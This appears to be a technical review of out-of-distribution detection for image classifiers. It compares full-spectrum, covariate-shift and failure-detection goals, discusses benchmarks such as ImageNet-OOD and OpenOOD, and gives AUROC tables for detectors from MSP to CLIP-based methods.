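Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the main aim of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. If a classifier has a class for dogs but none for foxes, a detector should therefore accept a sketch of a dog, which a good enough classifier could label correctly, and flag a fox, which the classifier has no correct label for. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark suite, follows the same rule. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, most researchers in the field take "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels.

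One of the full-spectrum benchmarks shows why this goal is attractive. The classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from about 4,900 chest X-rays in a single Spanish image bank. X-rays from two other sources count as in-distribution, because a useful system has to work on other hospitals' machines, while bone X-rays and CT scans count as out-of-distribution. But the 375 X-rays from the other sources all show COVID-19. A classifier that answered "COVID-19" for every unfamiliar-looking X-ray would score perfectly on them, so the benchmark can't show whether a detector should accept the classifier's answers on X-rays from those machines.

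The argument's weak step is to infer what a detector should do with the classifier it has from what a good classifier could do. Averly and Chao report in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that ResNet-50, a standard image network, classifies 24.1% of ImageNet-Sketch and 36.2% of ImageNet-R correctly. With this classifier, a detector that accepts every sketch lets through about three wrong answers for each right one. A defender of the argument can reply that researchers should fix the classifier instead. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to decide what to do with today's classifier.

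### Flagging any change

Engineers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, which gives little information about its accuracy on other data. Accuracy often falls when the inputs change, and Yang and colleagues identify this as the motivation for work that rejects shifted inputs. Once the system is in use, the true labels are usually missing, so nobody can check directly whether accuracy has fallen, but a detector can look for a change in the inputs.

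Sometimes a detector needs to flag the shift itself. In Gabetni and colleagues' example of detecting AI-generated images, a classifier may correctly label a generated picture of a dog, but an investigator looking for fakes still needs it flagged. They also mention finance, healthcare and sensor systems, where a gradual shift can warn that predictions are becoming unreliable. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) also aims to detect covariate shift. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses the broadest definition, counting data as out-of-distribution whenever the joint distribution P(X, Y) has changed.

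Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, put new classes and changed inputs under one variable d, which says only whether an input comes from the training distribution. Ordinary softmax probabilities, they point out, take for granted that it does. By the rule for conditional probability,

P(y | in, x) = P(y, in | x) / P(in | x),

where "in" means that x is in-distribution. If an odd image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution, and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a dog, the classifier reports "dog" with 90% confidence.

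Hsu and colleagues build this fraction into the network. They compute each logit as hₖ(x) / g(x), where g lies between 0 and 1, in the hope that hₖ will behave like the numerator and g like the denominator. The detection score is then either the largest hₖ or g itself. Training uses no out-of-distribution data, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees hₖ and g will behave this way.

The test used DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture in 345 classes. The classifier was trained on photographs of 173 of these classes. The cosine-similarity version of the score had an AUROC of 69.8% on photographs of the other classes, 84.5% on sketches of the familiar classes, and 89.1% on sketches of the other classes. For MSP, the figures were 75.1%, 75.5% and 81.8%. In this test, the new method was worse than MSP at detecting unfamiliar classes in photographs. It would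 flag a familiar object in a sketch much more readily than an unfamiliar one in a photograph, which is acceptable only if the user wants both flagged.

The main objection is that shift detection discards good predictions. Li and colleagues complain that detecting natural shifts has become popular when models should be generalising to them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with CIFAR-10 photographs brightened in three steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A perfect shift detector that flagged the first step would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one. It is also unclear from the definition at which step the photos become out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

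Overlap between the two distributions also limits any detector that judges images one at a time. If a new camera produces a photo that the old one could equally well have produced, shift detection still requires the detector to flag it, although nothing in the image shows which camera took it.

### Flagging the classifier's errors

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that if the purpose of detection is to stop classifiers from failing silently, as most papers on detection say, a benchmark should measure how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones. Most benchmarks instead measure how well it separates two datasets, and so reward a detector for accepting ordinary photos that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues add that benchmarks don't need to use dataset membership as a substitute for correctness,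 since their images have labels and anyone can run the classifier on them. They call the inputs that a model gets wrong out-of-model-scope, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the idea to aircraft that land by camera. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats out-of-distribution detection and failure prediction as complementary and evaluates them together.

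Averly and Chao define the goal with a label z for each input. If f(x) is the classifier's answer and y the true class, then z = +1 (accept) when f(x) = y, and z = −1 (flag) otherwise. Inputs from new classes always get −1. The other two goals are special cases. New-class detection gives the same labels if the classifier is right on every input from a known class, and shift detection does if the classifier is right on every ordinary input and wrong on every shifted one. Real classifiers meet neither condition. This argument assumes that the purpose of flagging is to avoid errors, so it doesn't apply to detecting generated images.

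Averly and Chao compared five scores across several classifiers on ImageNet. MSP was generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, on both ordinary and shifted images, which makes sense because classification training acts directly on the probabilities that MSP uses. No score was best throughout for new classes. They also found that wrongly classified ordinary photos tend to have low scores. The threshold is therefore higher when it is set to accept 95% of the correctly classified ordinary photos instead of 95% of all ordinary photos, and with this higher threshold all five scores detected more new-class images.

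MSP still missed many errors. ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.8% of ImageNet-R images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photos, MSP flagged 28.4% of the ImageNet-R images, so it caught fewer than half of the errors even if every flagged image was misclassified. CLIP-ResNet-50, a similar network with more varied training data, misclassifies only 39.4%, but MSP flagged 7.7%, so it caught at most a fifth of the errors. The lower flagging rate looks bad for shift detection but partly good for failure detection, because there were fewer errors to flag.

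Averly and Chao also conclude that errors on shifted images are easier to detect when the classifier is more robust. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they used the F1 score, which rises with the classifier's accuracy even if the detector accepts every image. F1 combines the share of accepted images that the classifier got right with the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepted. A detector that accepts everything therefore scores 2a / (1 + a), where a is the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet-R, that gives an F1 score of 0.53 with ResNet-50 and 0.75 with CLIP-ResNet-50.

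A related problem affects failure detection in general, because the images a detector should flag are the ones its classifier gets wrong, and these differ between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each rank four images by confidence. Classifier A gets only its third image wrong, while classifier B gets only its first image right. B's confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, with an AUROC of 100% against 67% for A, but A is more useful because it gets three images right and B gets one. Jaeger and colleagues recommend instead the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. For A, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. For B, they are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.48.

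### A cat in a dog-versus-vehicle classifier

New-class detection depends on knowing which inputs belong to a new class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for dogs and vehicles that receives a cat. The cat belongs to a new class by name, but the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is a shifted example of an existing class.

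Failure detection has the same problem. A classifier that labels a photo of a cat "dog" is wrong, but if its owner renames that class "animal", the same output becomes right, although the network hasn't changed. Jaeger and colleagues describe a classifier for apes and bears that is given kinds of ape missing from its training set, and they treat these as known-class inputs. These apes are new to the classifier in much the same way as the cat, but the label "ape" happens to be broad enough to cover them.

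Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet, to build a test set without such cases. For each ImageNet class, they found the broadest category it could stand for without absorbing another class, then excluded candidates that fell inside any of these categories. They also removed all organisms, because WordNet handles everyday groupings such as "herbivore" inconsistently. The remaining 637 classes are unusually clear cases of novelty, but results on them are only indirect evidence about new species.

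Another way to settle borderline cases is to ask what the task depends on. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, adopt the view that a shift should count only if it affects a factor of interest. A known object against a new background is then acceptable for an object classifier but not for a scene classifier. For medical images, their factors include image quality and patient group, so a child's chest X-ray is out-of-distribution for a system trained on adults, even if the possible diagnoses are the same. A full-spectrum benchmark would count it as in-distribution.

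### When the image no longer shows the answer

A corruption can destroy the information a classifier needs without changing the set of classes. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one heavily brightened photo of a dog still counts as a dog. Corruption benchmarks keep the original label, so a detector meant to flag only new classes should accept the photo.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should reject inputs with some covariate shifts. In medical images, an artefact can hide or remove the visual cues for a diagnosis, and the classifier may still give a confident answer. Better generalisation can't recover information the image lacks, so they argue that the system should discard the prediction even when it is right, because it may be right by coincidence. They accept that shifts range from harmless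 to disabling with no agreed boundary, and in their experiments, which include images of skin lesions, they specify beforehand which artefacts the detector should flag.

Lucky answers are also a problem for the definition of failure detection. As an extreme case, suppose someone leaves the lens cap on, so that every photo is black. Half of the photos are of cats and half are of dogs, and the classifier always answers "cat". By Averly and Chao's definition, the detector should accept the cat photos and flag the dog photos. Since the photos are identical, any score gives them all the same value, so its AUROC is 50%.

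A more workable goal is to flag inputs on which the classifier's chance of being right is low. That chance is 50% for every black photo, so a system that requires 90% would reject them all, including those the classifier guesses correctly. This version of failure detection addresses most of Anthony and colleagues' objection, but it requires a trustworthy estimate of the chance of being right on shifted inputs, and softmax probabilities may not provide one.

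*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the network's internal features instead. The monitor discards a prediction if the features that the output normally relies on are absent, even when the image looks valid and the network's confidence is high. The paper uses the term out-of-model-scope for predictions without this internal support, while Guérin and colleagues use it for wrong predictions.

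Sketches have zero density under a training set of photographs, so a builder cannot use the training data to confirm that the labelling rule still holds for them. Suppose one rule identifies an animal by its outline and another by its fur. Both rules could give the right label for every training photo, but they can still give different labels to a line drawing, which has an outline and no fur. The builder can find out which rule people follow only by collecting some drawings and having people label them.

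### Semantic and covariate space

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, define the two kinds of shift by the geometry of the training classes and not by their names. They assume that each class k forms a round, normally distributed cloud of feature vectors with mean μₖ. The semantic space S consists of the directions in which the class means differ:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …).

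The covariate space C consists of the remaining directions, in which all the class means agree.

Suppose the mean for dogs is (−3, 1) and the mean for vehicles is (3, 1). The difference is (−6, 0), so S is the first axis and C is the second. Cats with a mean of (−3, −2) differ from dogs only in C, so they are a covariate shift for this classifier. Cats with a mean of (−1, −2) also differ in S, so the shift is partly semantic. A researcher can therefore answer the question about the cat by measuring features.

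Long and colleagues then prove a limit on detection. They consider a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. To simplify, they assume that its average predicted probability is the same for every class throughout training, and that each weight has the same sign as the covariance between its input and the class probability. The classes do not differ along C, so weights in those directions do not help, and training brings them to zero. If a new class has the same mean as a known class within S, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both, so no score computed from those outputs can do better than chance. They call such cases intractable and propose that benchmarks use only new classes whose means lie at least a set distance from every known class within S.

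The result is stated for any post-hoc detector, but the proof covers only detectors that use the classifier's outputs. A detector that measured the features directly could flag the cats at (−3, −2), which are three units from the dogs along the second axis. In a deep network, though, training may have removed this difference from the features.

An experiment with dog breeds suggests that a network often loses the differences between inputs it was trained to put in the same class. ImageNet has 126 classes of dog. One ResNet-18 network learned 100 of these breeds as separate classes. Another learned the same 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. Both networks were then tested on detecting the 26 remaining breeds. The AUROC of the energy score was 74.9% for the first network and 51.5% for the second. The nearest-neighbour score, which uses the network's features,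 fell from 74.1% to 50.0%. The second network could still detect new objects other than dogs, with an energy-score AUROC of 81.5%.

By the theorem, a shift that stays within C doesn't change the distribution of the classifier's outputs, so it doesn't harm accuracy, and missing it matters only if the goal is to detect the shift itself. But many of the changes that researchers call covariate shift also move features along S, as when a blur halves a dog's features from (−3, 1) to (−1.5, 0.5). Under the distance rule, a set of blurred dogs could qualify as a tractable new class, although they are still dogs. The definition is therefore more useful for predicting what can be detected from a classifier's outputs than for deciding which inputs to flag.

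In a similar case, a network that Li and colleagues trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks failed to detect dogs as out-of-distribution. They conclude that a classifier is the wrong tool for the task. Long and colleagues would instead drop such a case from the benchmark if the dogs matched a known class within S. Dropping it is fair when the aim is to compare scores on one network, but a system in use will still receive images of dogs.

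Since S depends on the training labels, a builder can change what is detectable by choosing different labels. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tested this on fetal ultrasound, with classifiers trained for four different tasks. When image quality changed strongly, features from the classifier trained to identify the scanner revealed the shift much better. A hospital that needs to notice new equipment might gain more from training a second network to recognise scanners than from trying another score on the main network.

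## Evidence: finding new classes when familiar classes look different

In a full-spectrum evaluation, a detector trained on dogs but not foxes should flag a fox and accept a sketch of a dog. Many detectors that find new classes well among ordinary photographs do much worse in this evaluation. Some give familiar objects in an unfamiliar style lower scores than objects from new classes.

### The first full-spectrum benchmarks

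Yang, Zhou and Liu built three benchmarks in 2022, one of the chest X-rays described earlier, one of digits and one of small colour photographs. In the digit benchmark, a small network learns from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The known-class test images are 10,000 more MNIST digits, 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection and 26,032 photographs of house numbers. The most similar new classes are printed letters and pictures of clothing, whose backgrounds resemble those of MNIST.

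When only MNIST digits counted as known, MSP, the energy score and two other older detectors separated digits from letters with an AUROC of at least 88%. When the other digits also counted as known, MSP fell to 32.5% and the energy score to 25.5%, so the digit had the higher energy score in only about a quarter of random digit-letter pairs.

The added digits make up 78% of the known-class images. If the energy score still ranked MNIST digits above letters in 88% of pairs, it must have ranked the added digits above letters in only about 8%. A network trained on MNIST probably misclassifies many house numbers, so some of these low scores would be correct if the goal were to detect misclassified images.

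The other benchmarks gave mixed results. With small photographs, the energy score averaged 65.9% on the most similar new classes, compared with 71.6% for MSP. With chest X-rays as the known images, the energy score had an AUROC of 77.8% on bone X-rays but 13.1% on CT scans.

Yang, Zhou and Liu also tried a score that used only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style, such as texture and contrast. In the standard MNIST test, this score had an AUROC above 99.7% on all six sets of new classes. A detector could therefore do almost perfectly on this test with very little information about what an image depicts.

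### SEM: subtracting the style

Their remedy, called SEM, subtracts a measure of how unusual the style is:

SEM = log p(x) − log p(s),

where x is the vector of final-layer features and s contains the first-layer means and standard deviations. A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions fitted to the training images, supplies each density. The reasoning is that x reflects both content and style. If the two are independent, p(x) is the product of a content density and a style density, and subtracting log p(s) leaves only the content.

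Suppose an ordinary digit has log p(x) = −20 and log p(s) = −5, so its SEM score is −15. A strange style might lower both terms by 15, to −35 and −20, leaving the score unchanged. A letter in a familiar style might have log p(x) = −35 and log p(s) = −5, for a score of −30. The detector can accept both digits and flag the letter, even though log p(x) is the same for the letter and the strange digit.

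On the most similar new classes in the digit benchmark, SEM averaged 88.5%, against 69.8% for Mahalanobis distance and 31.6% for the energy score. It also led on the X-rays, with 97.2% against 80.0% for Mahalanobis distance. Most of the improvement on digits came from the Gaussian mixture on the final features, which reached 87.3% without subtracting the style. Subtracting the style helped more on the less similar new classes, where it raised the average from 60.8% to 69.7%.

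Subtracting log p(s) can also overcorrect for style. If an unfamiliar style lowers log p(s) more than log p(x), the SEM score rises, even for a new class. This may be why SEM did badly when the known classes were ten kinds of animal and vehicle and the new images were MNIST digits. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known-class images, it accepted 99.7% of the digits. SEM also discards useful information when the known images have not changed. In the ordinary MNIST test, its AUROC on texture images was 77.3%, while the four older detectors all exceeded 99%.

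### Full-spectrum tests on ImageNet

*OpenOOD v1.5* extended full-spectrum evaluation to ImageNet. The known-class images are ordinary test photographs plus images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. The harder new classes come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. Three easier sets contain plants from iNaturalist, textures, and varied photographs from OpenImage-O. The benchmark's developers grouped the sets by how well detectors performed on them, because it is hard to say which classes are conceptually close to ImageNet's 1,000. They concluded that the full-spectrum setting was a significant challenge for every approach they tested.

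Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compare the benchmark's standard and full-spectrum results for a ResNet-50. MSP falls from 80.6% in the standard test to 66.6% in the full-spectrum test, and the nearest-neighbour score falls from 80.6% to 63.9%. The maximum logit beats MSP by 2.4 points in the standard test but trails it by 0.9 points in the full-spectrum test. The classifier's accuracy is 76% on the ordinary photographs and 54% on the mixed set.

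These tests do not isolate the cause of the drop, because the new-class sets, like those in older benchmarks, also differ from the training set in appearance.

### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

To limit that problem, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Both went through the same collection process, so their photographs should look alike. The selection had four main steps:

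1. They removed the 1,000 known classes along with all their broader and narrower categories. "Frozen dessert", for example, had to go because it includes the known class "ice cream". Despite the exclusion of organisms described earlier, the published list still contains a few people, such as "nurse" and "referee".
2. They compared each remaining candidate with known classes that share its immediate parent in WordNet, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". This reduced the work to 13,831 pairs, from which they picked 1,000 visually distinct classes.
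3. They excluded candidates that fell inside the broadened versions of the known classes described earlier.
4. They inspected the 1,000 remaining images closest to ImageNet photographs. This removed "aqualung", for instance, because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a known class.

The result was 31,807 images in 637 classes, after about 26 hours of manual selection and review. The second step assumes that classes with different parents rarely look alike, so some ambiguous images may remain.

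Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then tested nine detection scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. One score, Max-Cosine, is the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class's weight vector. Another, ASH-B, is a version of ASH that gives all surviving activations the same value. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over the networks. The new classes always come from ImageNet-OOD, while the images of the known classes differ by column.

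| Score | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy score | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
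| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

All nine scores fall below 50% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. For the energy score on ImageNet-R, 38.9% means that if one picks a random rendition of a known class and a random photograph of a new class, the new class gets the higher score about 61% of the time. The detector is more likely to treat a painting of a dog as out-of-distribution than a photograph of a toothbrush. (The paper's own explanation of these figures reverses the direction by mistake.)

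Reversing the energy score would raise its AUROC on ImageNet-R from 38.9% to 61.1% but lower it on ordinary photographs from 79.9% to 20.1%, so it would not help a system that receives both kinds of image and needs one rule for both. If half the known-class images are ordinary and half come from ImageNet-R, the unreversed energy score's AUROC is 59.4%, the average of 79.9% and 38.9%, and MSP's is 63.9%. A full-spectrum result therefore depends heavily on the mix of images the benchmark's designers chose.

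On OpenImage-O, a common test set from another source, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points and ASH-B beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM only matched MSP, ASH-B was slightly worse, and no score beat MSP by more than 0.9 points. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the images on which the methods disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag texture-like images and ASH-B images resembling text. Much of the advantage on OpenImage-O may have come from such differences in appearance.

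### Distance, zoom and untrained networks

One objection is that a painting of a dog may be further from ImageNet than a photograph of a toothbrush. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a network trained without labels on a different dataset. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD by this distance into 100 groups each, then measured how well a ResNet-50 separated each group from ordinary ImageNet.

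At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct all detected ImageNet-R more readily than ImageNet-OOD. The researchers fitted a straight line to each dataset's results. With the energy score, the intercept's 95% confidence interval was 0.850 to 0.874 for ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 for ImageNet-OOD. With MSP, the two intervals overlapped. The intercept is the line's value at distance zero, so the difference between intercepts equals the gap at other distances only if the lines have the same slope. The distance also depends on the network used to measure it, which may not capture style well. Even so, the experiment makes it less likely that distance alone explains the difference in detection.

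They also give the example of an ostrich photograph that the classifier labels correctly with almost 100% confidence. MSP, the energy score, ViM and ReAct all rank it above at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After they zoom in on the bird, the classifier still labels it correctly with 98% confidence, and MSP ranks the image above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. But the energy score ranks it above only 83.7%, and ViM and ReAct above only about 61%. Zooming in can therefore lower a detection score sharply while barely changing the prediction, though one photograph does not show how common this is.

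Another check used five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about any class, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky expected a sound detector to perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to score heavily blurred photographs as out-of-distribution, and very noisy photographs and ImageNet-R images as more typical than ordinary photographs. The effect on corrupted images also appeared in two other kinds of network, except with ViM in one of them.

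This check is weaker evidence about real detectors. Random filters can still respond to blur, and a detector meant to notice blur should use that information. The direction for ImageNet-R is also the opposite of that in trained networks, so a bias present before training cannot alone explain the scores in the table. The chance result on ImageNet-OOD is more useful because it suggests that the dataset's images resemble ImageNet's in basic properties such as texture and contrast.

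### Are the low scores just catching errors?

Classifiers often misclassify ImageNet-R images, so a low score on one may be a useful warning. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each method's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured the share of correctly classified images it also flagged. MSP flagged 18% of these images on ordinary ImageNet, 42% on ImageNet-R and 54% on ImageNet-C. The energy score flagged 19%, 61% and 67%. The classifier got all of these images right, so its errors cannot fully explain these false alarms.

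Under failure detection, MSP has a clear lead. With ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC is 86.9%, against 83.1% for the energy score, although the two scores are almost tied at new-class detection. The difference comes from the ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong:

| Comparison | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified photos against new classes | 86.9% | 85.4% |
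| Misclassified photos against new classes | 54.7% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified against misclassified photos | 86.4% | 76.2% |

The new-class AUROC is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. For a ResNet-50 that gets 76% of photos right, this is 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2% for MSP, and 79.9% for the energy score. The energy score is slightly worse in the first row, so its small overall lead comes entirely from ranking misclassified photos higher, which improves new-class detection but worsens failure detection.

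### Do newer post-hoc scores avoid the problem?

Those experiments date from 2022 to 2024. In 2026, Guglielmo and Masana published full-spectrum results for more than 20 post-hoc detectors, including their own method, RAS. The table gives some of their AUROC figures, in percent, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients produced by comparing the predicted probabilities with equal probabilities for every class.

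| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.7 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| Energy score | 52.9 | 60.3 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 90.3 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| ViM | 45.9 | 59.1 | 72.2 | 93.1 | 75.0 | 69.1 |
| RAS | 51.5 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 78.1 | 75.9 | 70.3 |
| ReAct | 55.3 | 64.5 | 87.9 | 81.1 | 79.3 | 73.6 |
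| GradNorm | 61.3 | 64.1 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| ASH | 54.7 | 66.4 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 81.5 | 76.3 |

Several methods now clearly beat MSP on average. ASH leads it by 8.5 points, and SCALE does about as well as ASH. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list SCALE at 76.8%, down from 88.9% in the standard test, using a slightly different average that gives the harder and easier groups equal weight.

But most of ASH's lead comes from the easier sets. It beats MSP by 20 points on textures and 13 on iNaturalist, but by only 1.5 on NINCO, and it does slightly worse on SSB-hard. The pattern is stronger for ViM, which scores 93.1% on textures and 45.9% on SSB-hard. SSB-hard comes from the same parent collection as ImageNet, so differences in appearance help a detector less there.

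GradNorm is the only score in the table that beats MSP on SSB-hard, but it does not beat MSP on every test. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared ordinary ImageNet with ImageNet-OOD using a ResNet-50, GradNorm scored 73.8% and MSP scored 79.2%. So newer scores have improved full-spectrum averages, but they do not reliably solve the harder case, where new classes look ordinary and known classes look unfamiliar.

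### Detectors built on vision-language models

Changing the model has made a larger difference than changing the score. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one network for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It classifies a new image by comparing the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled examples of the classes. Computing MSP from these similarities gives a detection score called MCM.

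Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, tested MCM and two related methods with a large CLIP model. NegLabel adds thousands of words from WordNet that are unlike the names of the known classes. Its score is

P / (P + N),

where P is the sum of the exponentiated similarities to the known class names, after division by a temperature, and N is the corresponding sum for the added words. ClusterMine works without a list of class names. It groups the training images into clusters, matches each image to its closest word, and takes the most common word in each cluster as a known concept. The remaining WordNet words serve as unrelated ones.

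The table gives AUROC in percent, again with ImageNet-OOD as the new classes. The first row repeats the earlier results for comparison. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because earlier classifiers got them wrong.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, 13 convolutional networks | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 55.5 | – |
| MCM, large CLIP | 89.7 | 78.8 | 85.8 | 70.8 | 64.2 |
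| NegLabel, large CLIP | 88.4 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
| ClusterMine, large CLIP | 91.5 | 85.9 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 80.0 |

With the large CLIP model, familiar objects in unfamiliar styles no longer tend to score below new classes. MCM uses essentially the same formula as MSP, so most of the improvement from 48.0% to 78.8% on ImageNet-R must come from the model. The CLIP model is much larger, and its training images probably included many drawings and cartoons. If so, ImageNet-R is a covariate shift from ImageNet but not from CLIP's training data.

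The additional words help too. If CLIP splits its probability almost evenly between two breeds for a sketch of a dog, MCM may fall to about 0.5. NegLabel adds both breeds in P, so its score can stay high. But ImageNet took its class names from WordNet, so the words that ClusterMine treats as unrelated very probably include the names of many ImageNet-OOD classes. NegLabel's 40,000 added words may include some too. This makes the test easier than detecting a class that nobody has named in advance, except for MCM, which uses only the names of known classes.

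Corruptions still make new classes harder to detect. When the known-class images come from ImageNet-C, ClusterMine's FPR95 averages 49% over six sets of new classes, about twice its value on ordinary ImageNet. Computing that figure requires setting the threshold on the corrupted images, which a builder with only clean images could not do.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the way CLIP is used also matters. They tested a smaller CLIP model on NINCO, first with ordinary ImageNet as the known images and then with shifted images included. AUROC fell from 75.1% to 66.2% when CLIP used only class names, and from 76.9% to 60.4% when a linear classifier was trained on the same image features with ImageNet labels. Training on ordinary photographs apparently made detection slightly better when the known images were ordinary, but less robust to shifted ones.

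Their own detector, COOkeD, averages the predictions of a standard classifier, CLIP with class names, and a linear classifier on CLIP's features. With a larger CLIP model, it raised accuracy on the full-spectrum ImageNet images from 54% to 74%. But its average AUROC was 75.4%, slightly below the 76.8% that SCALE reached with a ResNet-50 alone, so a more accurate classifier does not always give a better detector.

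CLIP is also less useful for images unlike those it was trained on. In a test of detecting held-out types of land use in satellite photographs, CLIP with class names reached an AUROC of 72.5%, while a much smaller ResNet-18 trained on satellite images reached 94.9%.

### One score cannot identify the kind of shift

Even a score that reacts to every shift may not distinguish one kind from another. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Some test images show the known classes after a flip or tiny pixel changes designed to fool the classifier. Others show new classes, such as butterflies or handwritten digits. Each group tends to score differently from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC is generally high. But the groups' scores overlap heavily with one another, whether the detector uses the energy score, Mahalanobis distance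 or another feature-based score.

The paper then tests whether a clustering algorithm or a small neural network can identify the group an image came from. Both do much worse at this than the detectors do at separating shifted images from ordinary ones. Part of that gap is expected, because choosing among several groups is harder than choosing between two. The overlap in scores is stronger evidence, because an image with a score in the shared range could have come from any of the groups.

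A proof in the same paper shows that if a single score gives the same value to different inputs, there are different distributions of inputs that it cannot tell apart. Suppose a set of blurred photographs of dogs and a set of sharp photographs of foxes all get an energy score of 4. No rule based on that score alone could separate the two sets. The proof does not show that blurred images and new classes will have overlapping scores in every application, and some scores may separate the particular shifts that a builder cares about.

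Keeping more than one measurement can help distinguish a new style from a new class. In the SEM example, the digit in a strange style and the letter in a familiar style had the same log p(x), −35, but their style terms were −20 and −5, respectively. A system that reported both log p(x) and the style term could flag the first image as a change of style and the second as a possible new class.

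## Evidence: detecting the change in the inputs itself

The test for detecting the shift itself is whether a detector can tell ordinary photographs from changed images of the same classes. Existing detectors catch many of the changed images when the drawing style differs or the corruption is heavy, but they do little better than chance on photographs from a new collection or on generated images.

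### Post-hoc detectors on four kinds of shift

Gabetni and colleagues ran 14 post-hoc detectors on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and passes them through 12 processing blocks. The ordinary images came from ImageNet and the shifted ones from four of its variants. The table gives AUROC in percent for seven of these detectors and for DisCoPatch, a separate network trained for the task.

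| Detector | ImageNet-V2 (near) | GenImage (near) | ImageNet-R (far) | ImageNet-C (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.5 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| Maximum logit | 56.0 | 56.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| Energy score | 54.3 | 53.2 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| ReAct | 56.7 | 55.9 | 81.1 | 75.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6 | 59.4 | 86.0 | 75.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.3 | 59.5 | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| ViM | 57.9 | 56.0 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
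| DisCoPatch | 90.6 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 77.7 |

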